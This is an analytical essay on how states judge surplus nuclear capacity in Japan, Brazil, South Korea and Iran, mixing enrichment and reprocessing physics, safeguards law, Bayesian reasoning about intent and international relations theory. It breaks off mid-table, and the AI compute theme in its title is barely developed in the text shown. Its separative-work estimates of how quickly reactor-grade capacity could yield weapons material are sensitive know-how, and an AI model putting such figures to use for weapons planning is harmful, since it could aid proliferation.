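# Why Surplus Nuclear Capacity Is Read Differently in Allied and Adversary States, and What This Means for AI Compute

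## What is surplus nuclear capacity, and how much do the four countries have?

Surplus nuclear capacity is material or facilities beyond what a state's declared civilian nuclear programme can use in the near term. It matters because the materials that fuel power stations can also be used in nuclear weapons, after anywhere from a little to a lot of further processing. A country may acquire a surplus unintentionally, for instance by separating plutonium for reactors that then stay shut, or build one deliberately to keep the option of making a bomb, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which it has done.

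Governments have judged such surpluses very differently depending on the country. The United States and its partners have accepted a large plutonium stock in Japan, tolerated an enrichment programme in Brazil that is partly closed to inspectors, long refused enrichment technology to South Korea, and treated enrichment in Iran as a sign of weapons intent. Critics often call the four capabilities identical and attribute the difference in treatment to friendship. Friendship varies with the government judging, since Japan is an ally of the United States but a rival of China. A similar dispute has begun over AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, because their owners can use the same machines for commercial or military work. Whether the nuclear cases are similar enough to support the critics' charge depends partly on how much capacity each country has,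 and calculating that requires some physics.

### Two routes to weapons material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. A single centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, with each stage passing its product to the next. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%.

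The same machines do both jobs, and reactor fuel is much closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant has to strip out about 860 of the other atoms. To go on to 60% it strips out about 128 more, and from there to 90% only about four. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For a plant that takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

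P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in product, waste and feed. With natural uranium as feed and waste at 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium costs about 193 units. A plant has done roughly 71% of that work by the time its uranium reaches 5%, 90% of it at 20%, and 98% at 60%.

By the same formula, a bomb programme needs far less enrichment than a fuel programme. A large power reactor, of about one gigawatt, uses some 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and enriching that fuel to 4% takes about 105,000 units. Enriching enough uranium for one weapon, 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% purity, takes about 5,400. So a plant just big enough to fuel one large reactor could produce material for nearly twenty weapons a year, if its owner rearranged the cascades and nobody intervened.

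Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but every uranium reactor makes it when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, mixed with waste so radioactive that it protects the plutonium from theft or casual use for decades. Reprocessing removes that protection. Operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically extract the plutonium and uranium. They can then blend the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, for ordinary reactors. A conventional reprocessing plant therefore produces weapons-usable material in normal operation, unlike an enrichment plant that stops at 5% enrichment.

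### What the treaty permits and what inspectors can establish

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, binds all four countries as states without nuclear weapons. Article II bars them from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring such weapons, and Article III requires them to accept inspection. Article IV recognises an inalienable right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they keep to the ban, but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran reads the right as covering enrichment, but American governments have usually answered that a general right to nuclear energy does not include a right to any particular plant. The treaty does not limit the amount or purity of the material a state may hold under inspection.

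The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture". In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Levite and Dalton (2026) argue that a state can gather nearly everything a weapon requires without clearly breaking the rules, and that the treaty's negotiators understood this at the time. Many governments were willing to renounce the bomb only if they could later reverse that decision by leaving the treaty at ninety days' notice and keeping the plants and material they had lawfully built up.

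Inspection rests on a safeguards agreement, under which a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and inspectors check that none is missing. Much of the work resembles an audit. For example, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) shows that measured plutonium at the country's reprocessing sites in 2025 was 3.2 kg below the recorded amount, on a stock of about 3,780 kg. Measurement error or powder sticking to equipment can produce such a gap. Inspectors compare discrepancies with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount needed for one weapon. For plutonium it is 8 kg, more than twice Japan's discrepancy, and for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or above) it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

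An audit of declared material will not find material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons programme that had run alongside the sites they visited. The Additional Protocol, which followed, gives the IAEA wider information about states that accept it and lets inspectors visit places beyond their declared plants. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities only if both a safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol are in force, and only after an evaluation that can last years. It reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2025, with another 63 still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

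For states without the protocol, the IAEA can make at most a narrower finding, that their declared material stayed in peaceful use. It made that finding for 31 of them for 2024. The finding gives no assurance about undeclared activity because inspectors were limited in what they could look for, and it does not suggest that they found any.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton try to define three words that recur in arguments about countries that could build a nuclear bomb but have not. They complain that writers use the words interchangeably.

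In their scheme, latency is the unintended build-up of relevant skills and facilities through peaceful or other military work, with no plan for a weapons option. A hedging state deliberately develops the capabilities it would need for a weapon but chooses, for now, to go no further. A threshold state has gone further and could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They compare the latent state to a hiker on the lower slopes of a mountain, where day hikers and people bound for the summit share a path.

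If latency is defined by the absence of intent, an observer must first settle the disputed question of whether a country intends to build weapons. Many writers use the term more broadly to mean the technical ability to build them, whatever the intent. This broader sense is more useful for comparing countries, and it better fits how South Korean politicians use the term, since those who call for "nuclear latency" want it deliberately.

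The threshold raises the same problem. Levite and Dalton say that reaching it requires an intention to do so and a plan for turning the capability into weapons. They also judge that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but see little public evidence of active plans. Japan may well be at the threshold if only the time needed to build a weapon counts, but it does not meet their fuller definition. That time is itself a rough measure. A usable weapon needs fissile material, a working warhead, a delivery vehicle, forces able to handle it and a policy for its use. Outsiders mostly measure the fissile material because it is the hardest part to obtain and the easiest to count.

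### Four inventories

Japan publishes the fullest figures of the four, in the Cabinet Office's report and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's yearly data. The last reliable count for Iran dates from just before Israel and the United States bombed the country in June 2025. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives that count, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeats it and notes how much of it inspectors had checked. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes Brazil's plant, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Republic of Korea* profile covers South Korea's holdings.

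| | Japan | Brazil | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Material held** | 44.4 t of separated plutonium (end of 2025) | Low-enriched uranium for fuel | Plutonium only inside spent fuel; no highly enriched uranium | 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60% (estimate for 13 June 2025), plus larger stocks at lower purity |
| **Significant quantities** | About 5,550, of which about 1,240 in Japan | None known | None | About 10 |
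| **Plant** | Rokkasho reprocessing plant, under construction; Tokai reprocessing plant, being decommissioned; uranium enrichment | 10 centrifuge cascades; 30 more planned | No commercial enrichment or reprocessing | Before June 2025, 125 cascades with over 20,000 centrifuges at three plants, since destroyed or badly damaged; a fourth plant never inspected |
| **Civilian need** | MOX fuel for power reactors; none loaded in 2025 | Cascades meet about 70% of one reactor's demand | Large reactor fleet on imported enriched uranium | Bushehr power reactor runs on Russian fuel at 4.5%; a small research reactor uses 20% |
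| **Purity** | About two-thirds fissile isotopes | About 3–5% | Not applicable | Up to 60% |
| **Location** | 9.9 t in Japan, 21.7 t in Britain, 12.8 t in France | Resende | Reactor sites | Unverified; much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan |
| **Inspection** | Additional Protocol; broader conclusion | Safeguards agreement; no Additional Protocol | Additional Protocol | Non-compliance finding in June 2025; protocol unused since 2021; no access to bombed sites |

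Japan's 44,392 kg of plutonium equals about 5,550 significant quantities of 8 kg each. But 34.5 tonnes of it is in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities sent spent fuel for reprocessing, and Japan could not get it back in a crisis without those governments' help. The 9.9 tonnes at home equals about 1,240 significant quantities, which is the better measure of what Japan could do alone. The total is more useful for measuring how far separation has run ahead of use, and it is a mistake to cite it as a Japanese capability to make 5,550 bombs.

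Japan's total plutonium stock stayed at 44.4 tonnes during 2025 because Japan neither separated any plutonium nor put any into a reactor. The portion held in Japan rose from 8.6 tonnes only because 1.3 tonnes came back from France as MOX fuel for the Takahama power station. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium, so once it runs it could separate up to 8 tonnes, or 1,000 significant quantities, every year. Japan says it will burn what it separates, and will keep none without a specific purpose.

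In the Cabinet Office's table of declared civil plutonium stocks, Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that reports a large stock. At the end of 2024, Britain had 140.9 tonnes of unirradiated plutonium on its soil, France 113.7, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4, and all four have nuclear weapons. Among the other countries without them, Germany reported almost none, Belgium less than 50 kg and Switzerland less than 2 kg.

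Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. News reports often give the estimate as what Iran has now. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten significant quantities. The verified portion also comes to ten. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had earlier told the AP that the stock could allow as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

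The uranium's purity matters as much as its weight. Iran also had about 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5%, which contains about 300 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock does. But making one weapon's worth of 90% uranium takes about 1,540 units of separative work from the 5% material, compared with about 126 from the 60% material. A small hidden plant could therefore make it far sooner from the 60% material. According to the IAEA, no other treaty member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to 60%.

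That stock is even harder to explain by civilian demand. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The Tehran research reactor runs on 20% enriched uranium, but at five megawatts it needs little. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) noted that Iran had been using up its low-enriched uranium, which a power programme would save, to make higher grades. Levite and Dalton see no plausible civil purpose for this more highly enriched uranium. Iran's stated reasons for making it relate to the dispute over the 2015 nuclear deal.

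What Iran has today is unknown. Iranian officials have said that enrichment stopped because of the damage, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the 60% stock survived the 2025 strikes. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. In November the IAEA told its members that it still did not know the exact location of the fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. Iran replies that normal inspection cannot resume under threat of attack, and the bombing did interrupt inspection work. But inspectors had already lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional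 Protocol.

Brazil does not have a surplus in the ordinary sense. Its ten cascades at Resende, complete since late 2022, meet about 70% of the demand of Angra 1, the smaller of its two working power reactors. Brazil buys enriched uranium from Russia's state company Rosatom. Its own fuel company expects to meet the demand of both reactors by 2033, and that of a third, still unfinished, by 2037.

Yet a plant too small to fuel a country's reactors can still enrich enough uranium for bombs. Scaling down from the one-gigawatt case, 70% of the yearly fuel for Angra 1, a reactor of about 0.64 gigawatts, takes some 47,000 units of separative work. The same amount of work could in principle produce eight or nine weapons' worth of 90% uranium a year. This rough figure assumes that Brazil first ejected or deceived the inspectors, who have access through both the IAEA and ABACC, a joint inspectorate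 run by Brazil and Argentina. However, Brazil has not added an Additional Protocol (*Iran response to IAEA Board report*, Soldier of the Pen blog, 2025), so the IAEA has never been able to draw the broader conclusion about it.

South Korea has a large nuclear industry but almost none of the technology in dispute. It produces no separated fissile material, holds no separated plutonium and has removed its highly enriched uranium. It has a large amount of plutonium, but all of it is in spent fuel. Japan's spent fuel contains about 201 tonnes of plutonium, twenty times what the country holds at home in separated form, yet hardly anyone counts it as a weapons stock. South Korea would have to build a reprocessing plant before it could separate its plutonium, so its case is about whether it should be permitted to acquire that capability.

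### Does reactor-grade plutonium count?

The Japanese total matters only if the plutonium would work in a weapon, and some in the nuclear industry have long argued that its mix of isotopes rules this out. Bomb-makers want plutonium-239, but power companies leave fuel in a reactor for years, and over that time a growing share of the plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, notably plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the core is fully compressed, so the device blows itself apart early and yields far less than its designers intended. Other isotopes add heat and radiation, which make the material harder to handle and store.

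Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240 and well over 90% fissile isotopes. Japan's domestic stock is only 67% fissile isotopes (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241). Even so, the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple, first-generation bomb using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear power could make weapons from it about as good as those made from weapons-grade plutonium. A kiloton equals the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about fifteen kilotons.

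The United States has also disclosed that it exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Sceptics answer that the label then covered anything above 7% plutonium-240, so the material, which came from Britain, may have been much better suited to weapons than what a modern power reactor discharges. The objection is fair and weakens the test as proof, but it does not affect the Department of Energy's argument from physics, because even a premature detonation has a minimum yield large enough to destroy the middle of a city. For safeguards, the IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity whatever its grade, unless at least 80% of it is plutonium-238, which is too hot to use in a weapon.

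Japan's plutonium stock is best read as usable for weapons but second-rate. A government in a hurry could build weapons from it, but given time and a free choice, it would make purer plutonium in a reactor run for that purpose. No state is known to have built an arsenal from power-reactor plutonium.

### Where "identical" breaks down

Even apart from their reputations, the four countries differ in what they have. Japan has a huge stock of poor-quality plutonium that inspectors can account for almost to the kilogram. According to Japan's mission in Vienna, the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for Japan every year since 2004 (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). Japan's regulator counted 1,954 person-days of national inspection in 2025, and IAEA inspectors used their Additional Protocol rights of access 25 times. Iran had a far smaller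 stock of uranium, enriched much closer to weapons grade than any of its reactors required, and the IAEA cannot now find it. Brazil has a working enrichment plant but no excess product, and South Korea has no such plant and no excess product.

The countries' capabilities differ, so critics are wrong to say that Washington treats identical capabilities differently. But the size of the danger alone doesn't explain Washington's responses either. Counted in significant quantities, Japan's home stock alone is nearly 120 times what Iran had in June 2025, and Washington refused the ally with no stock for decades.

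## How does an observer get from capacity to a judgment of intent?

If the size of a stock does not explain how Washington treated the four countries, what American officials thought each country wanted must be part of the explanation. Officials could not observe those intentions directly or infer them from equipment that can make both fuel and bomb material. Levite and Dalton warn that no single sign of sensitive nuclear work is reliable, and that well-informed experts acting in good faith can disagree because they weigh the same signs differently. Probability theory offers a way to separate the reasonable disagreements from the unreasonable ones.

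### Updating on a surplus

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, fixes how far a consistent reasoner should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. Write W for "this state intends to build nuclear weapons" and E for a piece of evidence. Then

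P(W given E) / P(not W given E) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(E given W) / P(E given not W)]

The first bracket is the observer's prior, the odds they gave to weapons intent before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the state has weapons intent than if it does not. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of one and should not change the observer's estimate.

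Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose 90% of states with weapons intent would build up a surplus, and so would 30% of states without it, perhaps because their reactors stay shut for longer than planned. The likelihood ratio is then three. Before seeing the surplus, an observer gives a rival a 30% chance of weapons intent, or odds of 0.43. Seeing it triples the odds to 1.29, a probability of about 56%. If the observer gives a friendly state a 2% chance, the same calculation raises it to about 6%. The observer gives the same evidence the same weight in both cases, but now thinks the rival is more likely than not to want a bomb and the friendly state is very unlikely to.

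An observer can also use inspection results. Suppose inspectors give a clean report on the declared sites of 95% of peaceful states and 40% of states with weapons intent, which can do their secret work elsewhere, as Iraq did before 1991. Alternatively, inspectors might ask to visit another site and be refused. Suppose 60% of states with weapons intent would refuse, compared with 10% of peaceful states, which might be guarding commercial or military secrets.

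| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Friend | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 30% |
| Surplus | 3 | 6% | 56% |
| Surplus and a clean report | 1.3 | 2.5% | 35% |
| Surplus and a refusal of access | 18 | 27% | 89% |

The clean report nearly cancels the effect of the surplus for both states. But the rival that passes inspection still looks worse, at 35%, than the friend that refuses it, at 27%. The rival will find this outrageous, but it follows from the arithmetic alone. The gap between the two estimates also grows from 28 percentage points to about 62 after a refusal, so a widening gap does not by itself prove that the observer is reading the evidence unfairly. The rival's odds are 21 times the friend's in every row, so the observer has to be able to justify that difference in the starting estimates.

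The likelihood ratio can also legitimately differ between states if their civilian programmes differ. A country with many reactors has more innocent ways to end up with spare material than a country with one. Levite and Dalton suggest looking for evidence of this kind. Besides the IAEA's checks on a state's declarations, they would ask whether each activity fits its stated purpose in scale and sequence, whether separate activities together form a known route to a weapon, and whether the programme has the ordinary features of civilian work, such as safety rules and liability arrangements. An analyst can ask these questions about an ally's programme as easily as an adversary's, but answering them requires judgment. The method also requires the analyst to work backwards from the parts of a weapon, and any advanced nuclear industry will have some of those parts.

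The example also allows only two possibilities, weapons intent or none, so it leaves out hedging. A hedging state would almost certainly build up a surplus but might never build a bomb. Two observers who seem to disagree about a country's intent may be answering different questions, one about whether it is hedging and the other about whether it intends to build a bomb.

### Stakes and leverage

A government deciding what to do about a surplus must weigh the probability of weapons intent together with the harm that could follow from acting or not acting. Let p be that probability, H the harm to the government's interests if the state gets a weapon, and C the harm done by acting now, whether by withholding technology, imposing sanctions or going to war. If acting would prevent the state from getting a weapon, the government should act when p × H is greater than C.

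A government can respond differently to two states it suspects equally, because one state's bomb would do more harm than the other's. Suppose it sees a 6% chance that each state is seeking a bomb, and acting against either would do 10 units of harm. If the first state's bomb would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 6 and the government should leave that state alone. If the second state's bomb would do 1,000, the expected harm is 60 and the government should act. The level of suspicion that justifies action is 10% for the first state and 1% for the second.

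Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. This comparison is about what the owners might do with their weapons, which is a question about H. Writers often cite it when discussing how governments infer intent from capacity, but it takes both arsenals as given, so nobody has to guess whether either state wants nuclear weapons.

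Friendship is good evidence on that question but much weaker evidence on whether a state wants the bomb. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons while allied to the United States. According to Levite and Dalton, several states now appear to be considering threshold status, especially American allies that fear the United States will abandon its commitments to them. Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". An observer who gives an ally a prior of 2% therefore needs a reason besides the alliance, or at least reason to think the ally still believes in American protection.

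Governments also differ in how long they can safely wait before acting. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were clear, so it reacted early and interfered in other states' affairs. Jervis concluded that states able to survive being cheated need not act on the first ambiguous sign.

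A protector with leverage over an ally has the same kind of reason to be patient. Suppose the observer again sees a 6% chance that each of two states intends to build a bomb, and a bomb would do 1,000 units of harm. One state depends on the observer for its defence and reactor fuel, so the observer has a 90% chance of stopping it later. The chance of stopping the other is 20%. The expected harm from waiting is then 6 units for the dependent state and 48 for the independent one, leaving aside any harm from acting later. If acting now would do 10 units of harm, the observer should wait with the dependent state and act against the independent one.

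An ally's dependence on Washington does not by itself predict leniency, because leverage can also give a protector reason to intervene early. A protector that can threaten to withhold fuel or troops can easily stop an ally's programme at the outset, and this low C is a reason to do so.

This makes tolerance hard to interpret from outside. An American government that accepts an ally's surplus may believe the ally does not want a bomb, may think it could live with an ally's bomb, or may expect to be able to prevent one. These explanations imply different reactions when circumstances change. If an ally becomes less dependent on the United States while its nuclear programme and general conduct stay the same, a government that relied on leverage should grow nervous, while one that relied on its estimate of the ally's intentions has much less reason to.

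### What makes a state look threatening

Bayes' rule takes the prior as given. International relations scholars have tried to explain where the prior comes from, and their explanations lead to different predictions about which states will alarm which observers.

Jervis started from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany's army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the Germans knew that the same British fleet could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Each side could honestly call its own ships defensive and the other's a threat. But Jervis argued that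 a state will welcome the growing strength of another state it sees as a likely ally, as Britain and France each welcomed the other's rearmament after Hitler came to power.

Rational observers can reach these judgments. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that want only security drive each other into competition and hostility. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to treat trust as a belief about whether the other side would return cooperation or exploit it. On this account, a rival can earn trust through acts that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. A speech about peaceful purposes should hardly reassure an observer, but shipping enriched uranium abroad should reassure them a good deal, because a state that wanted a bomb would be giving up its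 best material.

Stephen Walt studied Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979 and concluded in *The origins of alliances* that states form alliances against threats rather than simply against power, and that ideology matters relatively little. He measures threat by a state's overall power, nearness, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Perceived intentions don't help much in explaining how observers interpret a nuclear surplus, because they are what needs explaining. But the other three factors imply that a neighbour within missile range will worry more about a given stock of plutonium than a distant government will, even if both are on equally good terms with its owner.

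Wendt would expect the relationship between the two states to matter most. He argued that material capabilities explain nothing by themselves, because they acquire meaning only through what states have come to understand about one another. If a revolution replaced a friendly government with a hostile one but left every centrifuge in place, Wendt would expect foreign judgments of those centrifuges to change sharply, in distant states as well as nearby ones. Walt would also expect alarm, but mostly among the neighbours. An observer of the kind Kydd and Glaser describe would ask what the new government had done, and how likely a peaceful government would have been to do the same.

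Each of these accounts predicts that observers will treat states with equal capacity differently, so evidence that they do does not show which account is right. Experiments that vary one feature of a hypothetical state at a time provide better evidence.

Wendt and Jervis also question the arithmetic's assumption that intent exists independently of the observer. Wendt argued that states which arm against one another help to create the enmity they fear. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis applied this idea to Iran and North Korea, assuming for the sake of argument that Iran wanted nuclear weapons, which it denied. If such a state wants them chiefly for protection against the United States, sanctions and threats will probably make it want them more. An observer who puts a rival at 56% and acts on that estimate may therefore raise the true probability. But the opposite mistake is at least as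 dangerous. In the 1930s, British leaders were mindful of how they thought the First World War had started, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy.

### Beliefs that resist evidence

Political leaders judge intent without calculating likelihood ratios. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that they tend to fit new information into the picture they already have, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the picture. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which had the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise a red spade than an ordinary card, and at first some mistook it for an ordinary one. Once they identified one such card, they spotted others much faster.

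Evidence about another government's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and that government may be trying to deceive. Jervis therefore did not consider every stubborn belief irrational. The astronomer Lalande missed the chance to discover Neptune in 1795 because he noticed that a star seemed to have moved and assumed he had made an error. But an astronomer who abandoned his theories after every odd reading would make no progress. In the terms of the worked example, someone with a strong prior should revise it only slightly in response to weak evidence.

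Being right also does not show that someone reasoned well. Jervis pointed out that Churchill, much like Chamberlain, fitted each Nazi action into what he already believed instead of weighing it with an open mind, and Churchill's belief happened to be correct. Still, Jervis thought officials and scholars more often err by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

In the extreme case, an observer sees an enemy as hostile by nature, and no conduct could improve that image. Scholars call this image "inherent bad faith". Hostile acts confirm it, and friendly acts look like weakness or a trick. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, started from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself. Scholars' usual example of inherent bad faith is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. *The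 self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examined his public statements on three subjects, including the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death and Soviet moves towards disarmament, and found that he could reinterpret anything that seemed to challenge his argument as support for it.

Leaders often voice fewer doubts than they have, so their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe. The record of what Eisenhower's government did is more mixed. In 1955 the Soviet Union made a concession on Austria, its first substantial one to the West in Europe since the war. Eisenhower called it a "gambit" really aimed at Germany (Bischof 1992, *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*). That sounds like an assumption of Soviet bad faith, but he may have been right about Soviet motives. Whatever Dulles thought of those motives, he asked for and got authority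 to negotiate an Austrian treaty.

Both men eventually changed their minds. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* dates the change to 1956, three years after Stalin died. A fully closed image would never have shifted, so the strongest version of the bad-faith account does not fit even the example most often used to support it. It is harder to settle whether three years was too long, because that depends on how much each Soviet step should have counted, and few officials write down a figure for that.

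### Telling updating from bias

Some errors can be identified without knowing the right prior, such as counting the same fact twice. If an analyst put the rival at 30% partly because of its surplus, that estimate already includes the surplus. Tripling the odds because of the surplus would raise the estimate to 56%, when it should stay at 30%. The error is less obvious when the evidence is ambiguous. An analyst who already suspects a state may decide that the high-strength steel it bought is for centrifuges, and later cite the purchase as independent confirmation of the suspicion. Jervis warned that, for this reason, many events give a belief less independent support than its holder supposes.

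Double counting can also favour the suspect. Five independent clean inspection reports would lower the estimate for the rival in the example from 56% to below 2%. But if the state has a hidden plant that inspectors never visit, every report will be clean for the same reason, and the fifth adds almost nothing to the first.

Treating openness as deceit breaks a different rule. An observer's estimate before asking a state to admit inspectors must equal the average of the estimates that would follow refusal and agreement, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example, the rival's refusal to open a further site raises the estimate from 56% to 89%, so agreement must lower it, and the same figures put it at 36%. An observer who would become more suspicious after either answer should have been more suspicious before asking.

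A state that wants a bomb might agree to a site visit because it has already cleaned the site. But if such states would agree as often as peaceful ones, they would also refuse as often, so neither response is evidence of intent. An official who treats agreement as a trick and refusal as proof of guilt is therefore not basing the judgment on evidence.

In 1949, during the American debate over the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet complaint was a sign of aggressive plans. But a Soviet government that merely feared attack would also have complained, so the complaint was little evidence either way. Jervis used the exchange to show how officials who are sure everyone knows their intentions are peaceful come to read any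 objection as proof of hostility.

Jervis's main remedy, in the 1968 article, was for decision-makers to state in advance what would count against their view. An official who writes in January that a particular inspection would be reassuring will find it harder to dismiss that inspection as a ruse in June. He also advised looking at contrary evidence all together, because people can explain it away piece by piece without noticing how much they have dismissed. And he distrusted positions in which every belief supports the same policy. For example, someone may think that a rival wants the bomb, that air strikes would destroy its programme, and that it would hardly retaliate. Those are separate questions, and a person who has weighed each on its own evidence will often find that at least one answer weakens the case for strikes.

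The same checks apply to judgments of friends, though officials have less incentive to use them there. Jervis thought that states that discover an important common interest tend to overestimate how much else they share, especially if they believe they can cooperate only with "good" states. His example was the United States, at least before 1950. In the worked example, a friend's refusal to admit inspectors should raise the estimate from 6% to 27%. An observer who leaves it at 6%, assuming the friend must have its reasons, makes the same kind of mistake as one who treats a rival's cooperation as a trick.

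## Why does Washington accept Japan's plutonium while Beijing calls it a threat?

American and Chinese officials use the same published figure for Japan's plutonium stock, 44.4 tonnes, so the case is an unusually good test of how much a judgment depends on the observer. American officials have mostly regarded the stock as an awkward leftover from a civilian programme, while China's defence ministry regards it as raw material for warheads. Which view is better supported depends largely on how likely Japan was to accumulate so much plutonium if it never wanted a bomb.

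### How the stock built up

From the 1950s Japanese planners expected uranium to become scarce and meant to rely on fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium from uranium-238 than they consume. A large breeder needs several tonnes of plutonium to start up, so Japan would have to separate plutonium from spent fuel years before it could use any. This reprocessing also took away spent fuel that the towns around power stations did not want to keep. In the 1970s Japanese power companies signed large reprocessing contracts with state-owned firms in Britain and France, and over the following decades they shipped about 7,000 tonnes of spent fuel there.

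Japan never built the commercial breeders it had planned. Monju, the prototype, started up in 1994, leaked liquid sodium the next year and had run for only about 250 days when the government abandoned it in 2016. The small experimental reactor Joyo has not run since 2007, and its operator has postponed the restart again, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026). The European contracts continued anyway. The power companies planned to burn the plutonium as MOX in 16 to 18 ordinary reactors by 2010, but they lost years after staff at a British fuel plant falsified inspection data in 1999, and the programme began only in 2009. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, every reactor in Japan had stopped, and most have not restarted.

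Japan began building its own commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, in 1993. The owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, hoped to finish in 1997 but has since moved the date back 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, expects the company to miss it, and on 3 July an official of the national energy agency told him that completion might slip, according to 埼玉新聞's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). Miyashita asked for a new schedule that the company could keep. In late July the company was still preparing supporting documents for the safety regulator, as a progress sheet in 福井県's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026) shows.

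If the plant does open, it will add to the plutonium stock before it helps reduce it. Under the company's January plan, Rokkasho would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). A neighbouring factory would not produce its first MOX fuel until fiscal 2030. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government advisory body, combined that plan with the power companies' forecasts. Japanese fiscal years start in April, and all figures are in tonnes.

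| Fiscal year | Plutonium separated | Plutonium used | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | up to 0.6 | 0.7 | up to 43.6 |
| 2028 | up to 1.4 | 0 | up to 45.0 |

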